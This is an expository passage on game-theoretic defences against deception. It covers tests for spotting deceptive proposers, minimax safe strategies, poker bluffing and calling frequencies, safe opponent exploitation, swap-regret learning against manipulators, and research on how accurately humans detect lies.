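Frequencies also don't capture order. The man who hid a coin alternately in the right and left boxes used each box half the time, so by frequency alone he would pass as random. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found a related problem when they tested a similar method on simulated players whose action probabilities changed at random from round to round. A score based only on overall frequencies was very poor at detecting wrong models, because any two such players look alike on average. Adding a score for how well the model predicted each action at the time largely solved this, though one of the combinations of scores needed much more evidence when there were many possible actions.

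The second version of the pattern test can detect order. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and compresses them with gzip, a program that shortens files by exploiting repetition. She then compresses the real sequence, which passes if its compression ratio is between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. With δ at 0.1, the middle 80 per cent pass. A long run of identical offers compresses too well to look random.

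The reward test works in the same way, with a setting called ω. The receiver simulates the totals that each type would have given her, and her real total must fall between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. With ω at 0.1, the middle 80 per cent pass, and with ω at 0.3, only the middle 40 per cent do. A larger ω makes the test stricter, although Alon and colleagues describe the opposite in one passage of their article.

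The two tests detect different deceivers. If an adviser lies only when the stakes are high, and no more often than an honest adviser makes mistakes, the frequency of his false advice may look normal. The listener will still find that she is earning less than she would with an honest adviser.

### Following one sequence of offers

Suppose the receiver initially thinks the three types are equally likely and sets ω at 0.1. A deceiver plans to offer her 50p, then 60p, then 10p in each of the remaining ten rounds.

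With Alon and colleagues' settings, a haggler opens with 50p only about once in 86 games, while a random proposer does so once in 11. When he opens with 50p, her belief that he is random therefore rises from 33 to 80 per cent. She accepts, and he then offers 60p. A haggler never offers more than she has already accepted, so she becomes certain that he is random, and no later offer can change her mind. Without the tests, she would end the game with £2.10 and he would have £9.90.

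With the tests, she strikes off both hagglers after the first round. About 95 per cent of their opening offers are 30p or less, so 50p is above their normal range. Only the random type remains:

| Round | Offer | Her total | Lowest total that passes as random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50p | £0.50 | £0.10 |
| 2 | 60p | £1.10 | £0.40 |
| 3 | 10p | £1.20 | £0.80 |
| 4 | 10p | £1.30 | £1.20 |
| 5 | 10p | £1.40 | £1.60 |

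The last column gives exact 10th percentiles, and 200 simulations would give values close to these. After five rounds, about nine in ten random proposers would have given her at least £1.60. She has only £1.40, so she rules out the random type too. No types are left on her list, and she refuses the last seven offers.

Her refusals cost her 70p and him £6.30. She finishes with £1.40 and he with £3.60. If her reward test had been too loose to catch him, the pattern test would soon have caught him, because the chance that five given offers from a random proposer are all the same is one in 14,641.

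She is 70p worse off than if she had kept accepting. The tests benefit her only if the prospect of losing £6.30 leads him to make better offers from the start.

### What the tests achieved in simulation

Alon and colleagues simulated the game with five values of δ and five of ω, running each of the 25 combinations 50 times. The deceivers knew about the tests and planned around them. The table gives the receiver's approximate average reward per round:

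| Proposer | No tests | Lenient tests | Strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50p | 40p | Close to nothing |
| Deceiver who wants at least 10p | 10p | Up to 20p | Less than 5p at some settings |
| Deceiver who wants at least 50p | 10p | Above 10p only at the most lenient setting | Below 10p |

Both deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers more and could no longer make only low ones. In one example, with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the deceiver's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. But a narrower gap doesn't necessarily make the receiver richer, because the gap can also narrow when she ends the game early and loses less than the deceiver does.

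The deceiver who wants at least 50p shows this most clearly. To pass strict tests, he would have to make offers that leave him with too little, so he tries to pass only when the tests are lenient. Otherwise he triggers the refusals early, and both sides earn little. Alon and colleagues regard this as successful deterrence because he no longer profits from the deception. But the receiver earns even less than she did when he was deceiving her.

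The less greedy deceiver can adapt more. He makes passing offers as long as they profit him, then makes one that fails and ends the game. Most settings improved the receiver's reward against him, and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half.

The tests also hurt the receiver when there was no deceiver. With random proposers, even lenient tests cost her about 10p a round, roughly what they gained her against the less greedy deceiver. If she met only those two kinds of partner, the tests would be worth using only when deceivers outnumbered random proposers.

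False alarms are common because each type has to pass again after every round. With exact percentiles and ω at 0.1, a random proposer fails the reward test in the first round if he offers nothing or the whole pound, which happens in two of 11 games on average. With ω at 0.3, he fails with any offer below 30p or above 70p, which happens in six of 11. Alon and colleagues found that the chance of a false alarm over the whole game was below one half at the most lenient settings and close to one at the strict ones. Refusing a random proposer's offers gains the receiver nothing, because it can't make him more generous.

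She can avoid some of these mistakes by ignoring surprisingly high totals, because only low totals are a sign that someone is taking too much from her. With ω at 0.1, this change alone halves the reward test's false alarms in the first round.

### A deceiver who is deceived himself

Alon and colleagues also tried the defence in a zero-sum game, where the fallback is much cheaper. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. A row player knows which table it is, but the column player doesn't. In each round, he picks a row while she picks a column, and she pays him the amount shown:

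| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player assumes that the column player picks a column at random. He therefore prefers the top row in table 1 and the bottom row in table 2, where his average payoff is 2 instead of 2/3. A level-1 column player can infer from his choices which table they are playing and pick the column where she loses nothing.

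A level-2 row player exploits her reasoning. If the real table is table 1, he starts with the bottom row, so she concludes it is table 2. She picks the left column, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4 to him.

A level-3 column player sees through the trick and picks the right column, so the row player has to pay her 2 each time he plays the bottom row. He can't model a column player who has seen through him, so he attributes her choices to chance and keeps losing.

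The players learn their payoffs only at the end, so he can't use the reward test. But he can use the frequency test to notice that she chooses the right column far more often than a level-1 player would. He then switches to minimax, which stops her exploiting him even though he hasn't worked out how she did it. In table 1, minimax means playing the top row, where he can't lose anything. She responds by picking the middle column, and neither player gains or loses.

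### When the deceiver knows the tests

A deceiver who knows the tests will try to barely pass them. In the invented game with ω at 0.1, he has to give the receiver at least £4.60 over the 12 rounds to pass as random after every round, compared with the £2.10 he had planned. He can get away with offering nothing in the last round, because she has no later offers to refuse, so his real minimum is a little over £4, still roughly twice what she would have received without the tests.

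The reward test therefore limits him to taking about as much as she might lose through bad luck with a genuine random proposer. If she raises ω to 0.3, he has to give her about £5.40 to pass in all 12 rounds, but she will then turn away most random proposers.

Her protection also depends on which types are on her list. Suppose she adds a proposer who always offers 10p, whatever she does. A deceiver can then offer 10p in every round and pass both tests. She would accept each offer, since she would believe that refusing couldn't improve the next one. Each type she adds is another that a deceiver can imitate, and the most dangerous are those who give her little and don't respond to what she does.

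The tests can't expose a patient liar before he betrays the listener, because until then his record is the same as an honest speaker's. The listener therefore still has to limit how much he could lose. Alon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a last-minute betrayal and compare it to the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who feeds the children well at first.

She may also miss a deceiver because she never puts him in a situation where he would behave differently. A player sees only the responses to her own actions, so she can't distinguish two strategies that differ only in how they respond to actions she never tries. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that their test had mixed success in rejecting wrong models of players who adapt to the other side. The test rejected wrong models significantly more often when the testing player acted at random, but it still missed many of the hardest cases.

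A listener can probe in the same way by occasionally doing something unexpected, such as refusing a reasonable offer early in the game. A haggler would raise his next offer, while a random proposer would ignore the refusal. A deceiver imitating the random type would have to ignore it too, even if raising his offer would have benefited him.

### When an honest stranger fails the tests

When the listener has ruled out every type on her list, she knows only that the speaker is some other type. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, she starts with a complete list of the lower types, so a deeper reasoner is the natural explanation. A real listener's list is never complete, so the adviser who made 12 false statements out of 40 might be lying when it benefits him, or he might be honest but poorly informed.

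A speaker can even fail the listener's test because he reasons less deeply than she expects. A level-3 listener who models only level-2 speakers may find that a level-1 speaker fits none of her models. Alon and colleagues suggest that she also model all the lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the speaker fits, so that one strange choice doesn't end the relationship.

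Before she retaliates, she should look for an innocent type that explains what she has seen. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) mentions changing the model as one response when a player keeps rejecting it. In the adviser's case, she could add an honest type with poor information and check whether his errors lose him money as often as they make him money. If nearly all of them make him money, poor information is a bad explanation.

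But the listener can't keep adding innocent types to her model until every speaker fits one, because a deceiver can imitate those too. Reasoning more deeply is also risky, because Alon finds in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that deeper reasoners can see intentions in random or harmless behaviour.

### Making the refusal credible

In the zero-sum game, the player protects himself by switching to minimax, so nobody has reason to doubt that he would do it. But a receiver who refuses every offer in the ultimatum game loses money. After the fifth round of the invented game, she gets 10p a round by accepting and nothing by refusing. If the deceiver expects her to give in, her threat to refuse won't change his offers.

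The simulated receiver is a program that always carries out the threat, and the deceiver knows this. A human receiver needs another way to commit herself. She could give the decision to an agent with written instructions to stop dealing once the tests fail. Better still, she could find another partner. If someone else would give her 20p a round, she would gain by leaving a man who offers 10p, so he would have no reason to think she is bluffing.

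The deceiver also has to know about the threat before he chooses his offers. Otherwise he will trigger refusals by accident, and both sides will lose money. Alon and colleagues note that when the players can talk, a warning may be enough to change his behaviour. The receiver can tell him that she checks his offers and will leave if they look wrong, without revealing the values of δ and ω. If he doesn't know the exact limits, he has to offer her more than the minimum to be sure of passing her checks.

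## Choosing actions that are safe whatever the speaker's strategy

A listener who can't tell how the speaker reasons can still protect herself. For each of her options, she works out the most that any speaker could make her lose, then picks the option where that loss is smallest.

### The safe mix in the invasion game

Suppose again that an undefended Calais is worth 1.5 to the attacker and an undefended Normandy is worth 1. The defender knows nothing about how this attacker thinks.

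| Defender's plan | Worst attacker for that plan | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the place the attacker names | Says "Normandy", lands at Calais | 1.50 |
| Guard the place he doesn't name | Says "Calais", lands at Calais | 1.50 |
| Always guard Normandy | Lands at Calais | 1.50 |
| Always guard Calais | Lands at Normandy | 1.00 |
| Toss a fair coin | Lands at Calais | 0.75 |
| Guard Calais with probability 0.6 | Any attacker who lands at either beach | 0.60 |

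The last plan is the safe mix, which keeps the average loss at 0.6 wherever the attacker lands and whatever he said beforehand.

The defender could write "Calais" on six slips of paper and "Normandy" on four, and draw one. He has to keep the result secret, since an attacker who learned it would land at the other beach. He also has to act on it. If he draws again whenever the announcement makes the first result look foolish, his choice depends on the announcement and the attacker can steer him.

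A post on the Alignment Forum, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, justifies this caution by assuming that the other side will have accurate beliefs and act rationally on them whatever strategy you choose. Each strategy then earns only its worst result, so the best choice is the strategy whose worst result is best. This assumption is close to true for a listener facing a speaker who reasons more deeply than she does, but if she knows that the speaker reasons shallowly, the safe mix may earn her less than another strategy would.

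In larger games, a computer can find the safe mix by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under a set of limits. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a game in which a raider must guess which of several sites is the real target. A guard who knows which one it is fortifies one site at a time while the raider watches and moves. The guard can fortify a decoy to mislead the raider, but this leaves less for the real target. In equilibrium, the guard does this only when it improves his own result.

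The raider doesn't have to estimate how many steps of reasoning the guard uses. But he needs to know the payoffs and the initial odds on each site, and the equilibrium doesn't protect him if he has those wrong.

### How often to bluff and how often to call

A poker bet works as a claim to hold a good hand, but unlike cheap talk, it puts the bettor's money at risk. Suppose the pot holds P and a player bets B. His opponent can fold, which gives him the pot, or she can call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins everything. Suppose also that she has a middling hand, which beats all his bluffs and loses to all his strong hands.

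If a share *x* of his bets are bluffs, calling wins her P + B with probability *x* and loses her B with probability 1 − *x*. She breaks even by calling when *x*(P + B) = (1 − *x*)B, so *x* = B/(P + 2B). She could profit by calling every time if he bluffed more often than this. If he bluffed less often, she could fold every time, so his strong hands would win only the pot.

She has to call just often enough that bluffing gains him nothing on average. A bluff wins P when she folds and loses B when she calls. If she calls with probability *y*, he breaks even when (1 − *y*)P = *y*B, so *y* = P/(P + B).

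| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often she calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 200 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

A larger bet supports more bluffing because calling it costs her more when the hand is real.

A player who calls correctly still makes many mistakes. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100, and the bettor has a strong hand in 60 of 120 deals. He bets all 60 strong hands, bluffs with 30 of his 60 weak ones, and gives up the pot with the rest. The caller calls 45 of the 90 bets. Thirty of those calls are against strong hands and lose 3,000 in total, while the other 15 are against bluffs and win 3,000. She wrongly suspects a bluff in two-thirds of her calls, and she also folds to 15 bluffs.

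Since her calls only break even, she might wonder why she should make them. If she stops, he will start bluffing with all his weak hands:

| How often she calls | Bettor's best reply | Her average gain per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Bluff with every weak hand | 0 |
| 40% | Bluff with every weak hand | 20 |
| 50% | Any amount of bluffing | 25 |
| 60% | Never bluff | 20 |
| Always | Never bluff | 0 |

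If she calls 40 per cent of his bets, each bluff earns him 20 on average, because he wins 100 six times in ten and loses 100 the other four. A player who reviews her calls one by one will see that most of them lost money, and she may start calling too rarely. She should instead compare the share of bets she calls with P/(P + B).

The mathematician John von Neumann showed why a player should bluff, using a simplified poker in which each player draws a number between 0 and 1 and the higher number wins. The first player can bet or check, and if he checks, they compare numbers for the pot alone. If the pot and the bet are both 100, he should bet when his number is above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check otherwise. The second player should call a bet when his number is above 5/9. A third of the first player's bets are then bluffs, as the formula requires. He bluffs with his lowest numbers because they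 have almost no other way to win, whereas a middling number often wins the pot after a check.

Harold Kuhn's three-card poker, published in 1950, gives the same frequencies. Two players each put 1 into the pot and draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Either can bet 1 if nobody has bet yet. The first player may bluff with the jack up to a third of the time, as long as he bets the king three times as often. A quarter of his bets are then bluffs, which is B/(P + 2B) with a pot of 2 and a bet of 1. The second player always calls with the king and calls a third of the time with the queen. A bluff with the jack therefore gets called two thirds of the time, which is P/(P + B).

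Researchers often treat bluffing in Kuhn poker as a model of deception, but Ahmadi and colleagues class it as mere unpredictability.

### What safety costs

The safe mix in the invasion game earns nothing extra from a foolish attacker, because he gets 0.6 at either beach. In poker, however, the safe strategy profits from some mistakes. In the earlier example, a bettor who checks a strong hand wins 100 instead of the 150 he would have averaged by betting. But the caller gains nothing if he bluffs too much or too little, unless she changes how often she calls.

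*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured what a safe player gives up in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Winnings were counted in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and a typical player needs more than a million hands to be 95 per cent sure of having beaten an opponent who is weaker by 10.

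One of their test opponents, A60, was a failed attempt at a program that would exploit other players. A near-equilibrium program beat A60 by 93 per hand. The researchers also built a program specifically to beat A60. To build such programs, they typically watched an opponent play five million hands, counted what it did in each kind of situation, and computed the best response to those counts. The program built to beat A60 won 2,170 per hand, more than 20 times as much as the near-equilibrium program.

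The same specialist lost heavily to every other opponent, including 701 per hand to a program called A80. The researchers built six more specialists for other opponents, and all six lost to A60, even though A60 was so weak. A best response fits every decision entirely to a model of the opponent, so when the model is wrong, it makes mistakes that even a poor player may happen to exploit.

Small errors in the model also mattered. The programs S1239 and S1399 used the same method and differed only in how long their computation had run. The specialist against S1239 beat it by 106, but the specialist against S1399 beat S1239 by only 75.

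### Trusting a model only part of the way

Johanson and colleagues propose a compromise called the restricted Nash response. In their example, a player has studied an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75 per cent of hands identically. He treats the other 25 per cent as if a skilled opponent were playing them.

Suppose a defender's records show that 80 per cent of attackers who said "Calais" landed there. He trusts the records with weight *p*, and he could reason as follows when he hears "Calais":

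1. He assumes that a share *p* of such attackers behave as the records say, and that the rest can do whatever hurts him most.
2. With *p* at 0.75, at least 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent, will land at Calais, even if all the others choose Normandy.
3. Guarding Calais is the better choice whenever more than 40 per cent land there, so he guards it.
4. With *p* at 0.4, the predictable attackers account for only 32 per cent of landings at Calais. The others can bring the total to exactly 40 per cent, so he uses the safe mix.

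The defender switches from the safe mix to guarding Calais when *p* passes one half. In poker, the strategy changes more gradually as *p* rises because the game has so many decisions. The player uses an equilibrium strategy at *p* = 0 and the best response to his model of the opponent at *p* = 1.

The defender could also start by deciding how much extra loss to risk. If he accepts a worst case of 0.7 instead of 0.6, he can guard Normandy as rarely as 30 per cent of the time. If the records are right, he loses 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5 on average, so he risks losing 0.1 more in order to reduce his average loss by 0.1. Johanson and colleagues connect the two approaches by proving that no strategy with the same worst case as a restricted response does better against the model.

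For the poker tests, they chose *p* so that the worst case was about 100 per hand in the simplified version of the game they used to compute strategies. The figures below are winnings per hand in the full game. The last column is the average over eight opponents, including the near-equilibrium program itself.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 56 |
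| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |

The restricted response gives up nearly three quarters of the winnings against A60 but loses at most 45 per hand to any other opponent in the test. Its winnings against A60 raise its average, however. Against the other opponents it wins about 7 per hand, while the near-equilibrium program wins about 51. A player should therefore specialise this way only if she has a fair chance of meeting the opponent she has modelled.

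A player who doesn't know who her opponent will be can prepare several responses and shift towards whichever is winning. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses to choose among and gave another program four best responses. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that neither had prepared for, the program with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the one with best responses did poorly. The researchers suggest that restricted responses exploit general weaknesses, which unfamiliar opponents may share.

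### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still earn less than the safe value. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, consider how a player can exploit an opponent's mistakes and still guarantee herself at least the safe value, by risking only what she has gained from the opponent's earlier mistakes.

If the invasion game has a third beach where rocks wreck every landing, an attacker who lands there gets nothing, although he could have averaged 0.6 at either of the other beaches. His mistake is a gift of 0.6 that the defender can risk in later wars. If the defender thinks the next attack will come at Calais, he can guard it outright, which risks a loss of 1 instead of 0.6 and uses up 0.4 of the gift. In a third war he can use the remaining 0.2 by guarding Normandy only 20 per cent of the time, which risks an average loss of 0.8.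 Even if both guesses are wrong, his average losses over the three wars are 0, 1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.8, the same as three rounds of the safe mix.

The defender must not count good luck as a gift. Suppose he repels a landing at Calais, credits himself with 0.6 and guards only Calais in the next war. An attacker who knows he will do this lands at Calais in the first war and at Normandy in the second. The first landing costs the defender 0.6 on average. He repels it 60 per cent of the time, and the second landing then costs him 1 instead of 0.6. His average loss over both wars is 1.44, compared with 1.2 under the safe mix.

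In the original game, which has only two beaches, the attacker can't make a gift, because either beach earns him exactly the value of the game against the safe mix. A defender who insists on complete safety therefore has to keep playing that mix.

This bookkeeping requires the player to know the safe value. Jeary and Turrini (2023) adjust the definition of that value because players have only approximate equilibrium strategies in large games such as no-limit hold'em. Their paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, has the same title as Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier one. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, under which a player who tries to exploit an opponent must be no easier to exploit than if she hadn't tried. A player whose ordinary strategy is already slightly exploitable can meet that standard, even though she can't guarantee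 the full value of the game.

### Learning without a model of the speaker

When the game is repeated many times, the listener can learn from results without deciding what kind of speaker she faces. Her regret is how much more she would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. A no-regret method makes her average regret per round shrink towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the speaker does.

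Always choosing the action with the best past total doesn't achieve this. The woman guessing the coin's location lost £51 over 100 rounds, and she could have avoided the loss by passing every time.

With multiplicative weights, a common no-regret method, the listener changes her mind more gradually. The defender could start with equal weights on his two options and, after each war, cut each option's weight by 10 per cent for every unit it would have lost. He then picks an option at random in proportion to the weights. After one landing at Calais, the weight on guarding Normandy falls by 15 per cent, and he guards it 46 per cent of the time. If ten attackers in a row land at Calais, he guards Normandy only 16 per cent of the time. The no-regret guarantee holds only if he makes smaller cuts when he expects more rounds.

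With the best methods, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Going from 100 to 10,000 rounds multiplies the bound on total regret by ten, so the bound per round falls to a tenth of what it was.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that low regret is enough to secure the safe value on average in zero-sum games. Whatever mixture of beaches the attackers choose over time, the defender would have lost at most 0.6 per war by sticking to one of his two options. A defender with low regret therefore loses little more than 0.6 per war, and he does much better if the attackers are predictable.

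He can also learn whether to believe announcements by keeping one set of weights for when the attackers announce "Calais" and another for when they announce "Normandy". If they always land where they say, he gradually comes to believe them and his losses approach zero. If they lie cleverly, the same argument applies to each announcement, and he still ends up with about 0.6.

### When low regret isn't enough

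In games that aren't zero-sum, a patient manipulator can mislead some no-regret learners. Deng and colleagues construct a game to prove it, and a shop with one rival can illustrate how it works. The rival either keeps the peace or attacks, while the shop expands, fights or waits. Each cell gives the rival's payoff first and the shop's second:

| | Shop expands | Shop fights | Shop waits |
|---|---|---|---|
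| Rival keeps the peace | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival attacks | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival can't gain by openly committing to a fixed policy. If he announces that he will attack more than half the time, the shop fights and he loses 2. If he announces half or less, he averages at most zero however the shop responds.

But suppose the rival keeps the peace for 50 rounds and then attacks for 50, while the shopkeeper always chooses the action with the highest past total. She expands during the peace and for the first six attacks. By then expanding has a total of −1, waiting has zero and fighting has −44, because fighting would have lost 1 in each peaceful round and gained 1 in each attack. So she waits in the remaining 44 rounds, and the rival gains 2 in each, or 88 altogether. Fighting would have been the right response to every attack, but its total doesn't get back to zero until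 the game is over.

She finishes with −1, and no single action would have earned her more than zero, so her regret is only 1 even though the rival fooled her for nearly half the game. The same trick works against several widely used no-regret methods, including multiplicative weights, because they follow past totals closely.

Swap regret detects the problem. For each action she took, the shopkeeper checks whether another action would have done better in the rounds when she took it. Fighting would have earned her 1 in each of the 44 rounds when she waited, and replacing her expansions would have gained her 1 more in total, so her swap regret is 45.

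To keep it low, she can in effect run a separate learner for each of her actions. The learner for waiting uses only the rounds when she waited. There was an attack in every one of those rounds, so the learner soon recommends fighting, and the long peace doesn't affect its recommendation.

Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, the manipulator can earn no more on average than he would by announcing his best fixed mixture of actions and keeping to it. Deception therefore gains him nothing extra, but he can still have an advantage. Committing openly always earns him at least as much as any equilibrium, and under mild conditions he can play against any no-regret learner and earn nearly as much as he would by committing.

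If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection. The only swaps are to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. Low regret rules out a large gain from either replacement alone, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the two gains. A listener who only chooses between buying and not buying therefore doesn't need to track swap regret.

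*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the stronger condition is also necessary in general. If a learning method can suffer swap regret of R, there is a game in which a manipulator earns R/2 more than by openly committing to a strategy. That game is tailored to the method's weakness, so a method with high swap regret may still be adequate in the game a particular listener plays.

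The protection is harder to achieve when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as how much she needs an item today. Mansour and colleagues found that running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each situation can still leave her open to manipulation. A stronger version of swap regret does protect her, but their method has to consider every plan that assigns an action to each situation. With three actions and ten situations, there are 59,049 such plans.

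A learning method with good guarantees isn't necessarily the best choice. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites a proof that in some games, multiplicative weights is Pareto-dominated, meaning another method does at least as well against every kind of opponent and better against some.

### Why safety is a poor guide when interests overlap

The worst-case calculation assumes the speaker wants the listener to lose, which is true in a zero-sum game. But a car seller only wants to make a sale. A buyer who prepares for the seller most harmful to her should never buy. In the market where half the cars were sound and half the owners of faulty ones admitted the fault, she would then earn zero instead of 25 per car. If the finance director prepared for the worst case, he would give every department £500,000, with a typical error of £289,000. Listening to a department head with a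 bias of £50,000 would reduce that error to £126,000.

Suppose two firms can each invest in a joint project. If both invest, each gains 10. A firm that invests alone loses 5, and a firm that stays out gains 2 whatever the other does. The safe choice is to stay out. But if the other firm says it will invest, it has no reason to lie, because it gains nothing extra when its partner invests alone. Investing is better on average if the statement has more than a 7/15 chance (about 47 per cent) of being true. If the other firm does invest, a firm that stays out for safety gives up 8.

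Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't solve this problem. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. In those games, a player's equilibrium strategy secures the safe value even if the other side is playing a different equilibrium. Outside them, it may not. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they crash if each follows a different one.

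Low regret can also mislead the listener, because regret compares her actions with alternatives while holding the other side's moves fixed. It ignores how he would have responded if she had acted differently. In the ultimatum game, a haggler raises his offer after a refusal. But against any fixed list of offers, accepting earns at least as much as refusing, so every refusal of a positive offer adds to her regret. If she follows a no-regret method, she will learn to accept whatever he offers, and he will never have to offer more.

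## Setting the right degree of suspicion

A listener whose interests partly overlap with the speaker's loses money by always playing safe, so she has to trust some speakers and refuse others. She will sometimes trust a liar and sometimes refuse an honest speaker. The right degree of suspicion minimizes her total loss from these mistakes.

### Why most flagged speakers are honest

Suppose 1,000 suppliers each offer a buyer a deal, and 5 per cent of them are deceivers. The buyer checks their references, which catches 80 per cent of the deceivers but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest suppliers.

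| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest suppliers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged suppliers, or about 30 per cent, are deceivers. Honest suppliers outnumber deceivers by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them means that more honest suppliers are flagged than deceivers. The check is still useful, because a supplier who fails it is about 30 per cent likely to be a deceiver, up from 5 per cent before the check, while one who passes is just over 1 per cent likely to be one.

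She should refuse a flagged supplier if the chance that he is a deceiver is above her break-even point. If an honest supplier earns her 100 and a deceiver costs her 100, that point is 50 per cent, and she should deal with flagged suppliers too. If a deceiver costs her 300, it falls to 25 per cent, and she should refuse flagged suppliers. If he costs her 10,000, it falls below 1 per cent, and she should refuse even the suppliers who pass. The table shows her average gain per supplier.

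| Loss from a deceiver | Deals with everyone | Deals only with those who pass | Deals with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 84.5 | 0 |
| 300 | 80 | 82.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 75.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −405 | −14.5 | 0 |

She should act on the check only when a deceiver would cost her between about 2.4 and 85.5 times what an honest supplier would gain her. This range stays the same if her gain and loss both double, but a bigger contract may attract more deceivers. If 20 per cent of the bidders are deceivers, the same check flags 160 of them and 80 honest suppliers. Two flags in three are then correct, so she should refuse flagged bidders even when her possible loss only equals her possible gain.

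She can also check the flagged suppliers again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, 32 deceivers and nine or ten honest suppliers will fail both. When a deceiver costs her 300, refusing only the suppliers that fail both checks raises her average gain from 82.5 to about 89, before the cost of the second check. Calling the same referees again wouldn't help, because they would probably repeat their mistakes.

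### How common liars are

All of this depends on the 5 per cent. Average rates of lying are misleading, because most people lie rarely and a few lie a great deal. *A few prolific liars in Japan* cites a diary study in which American researchers found that students told an average of about two lies a day and other people about one. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* reports that a few people also do much of the lying in the United States and South Korea, and advises investigators to establish how common lying is in each setting before they try to detect it. People lie mostly when the truth is a problem for them or a lie would gain them something, so a rate from one setting may be badly wrong in another.

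Because lies are unevenly distributed among speakers, a confirmed lie is very informative. Suppose 90 of every 100 speakers lie in 1 per cent of their statements and the other 10 lie in 41 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. If the listener catches a speaker in one lie, the chance that he is a frequent liar rises from 10 to 82 per cent, and the chance that his next statement is false rises from 5 to 34 per cent. One confirmed truth lowers the chance that his next statement is false only from 5 to about 3.5 per cent.

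### Judging by face, voice and manner

Many listeners have no references to check, so they rely on how the speaker behaves. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They left out studies in which the judges had special training, used a lie detector or already knew the speaker. The statements typically lasted just under a minute, and usually half of them were lies. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies.

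If the buyer judged her 1,000 suppliers this way, she would suspect about 24 of the deceivers and 370 of the honest suppliers. A supplier who seemed dishonest would have a 6 per cent chance of being a deceiver, up from 5 per cent before she met him. She should act on her impression only if she would lose between about 16 and 22 times as much to a deceiver as she would gain from an honest deal. If she would lose less than that, she should deal with everyone, and if she would lose more, with nobody.

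Experience doesn't seem to help people spot lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual score was about 75 per cent, which guessing could have produced. Someone who judges 16 statements by tossing a coin will get at least 12 right about once in 26 attempts, so a few good guesses don't show that a person can spot liars.

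Being more suspicious does not make a listener more accurate. In the studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how readily people called a statement a lie, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. In a standard statistical model, a listener of average skill who became suspicious enough to catch 70 per cent of lies would also disbelieve more than 60 per cent of truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication that found no link between how trusting people generally are and how accurately they detect lies.

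Distrust may even make people less accurate. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that participants made to feel distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately than those made to feel trusting. They suggest that distrust makes people think harder about supposed signs of lying, which are often false. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubts this explanation. He argues that most supposed signs have no connection with lying, so relying on them should leave people's accuracy at chance, not below it. He does expect careful thought to help when the content of a statement contains useful clues. A listener who doubts a supplier is therefore better off checking the delivery dates he gives than watching his hands.

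### Do people trust by default?

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposes that people presume others are honest unless something prompts them to think otherwise. Levine explains that this presumption makes communication efficient and is usually right, because most communication is honest, but leaves people open to occasional deceit. If 95 per cent of statements are true, a listener who believes every statement will be right 95 per cent of the time, while a listener with average skill at judging statements by the speaker's manner will be right only about 60 per cent.

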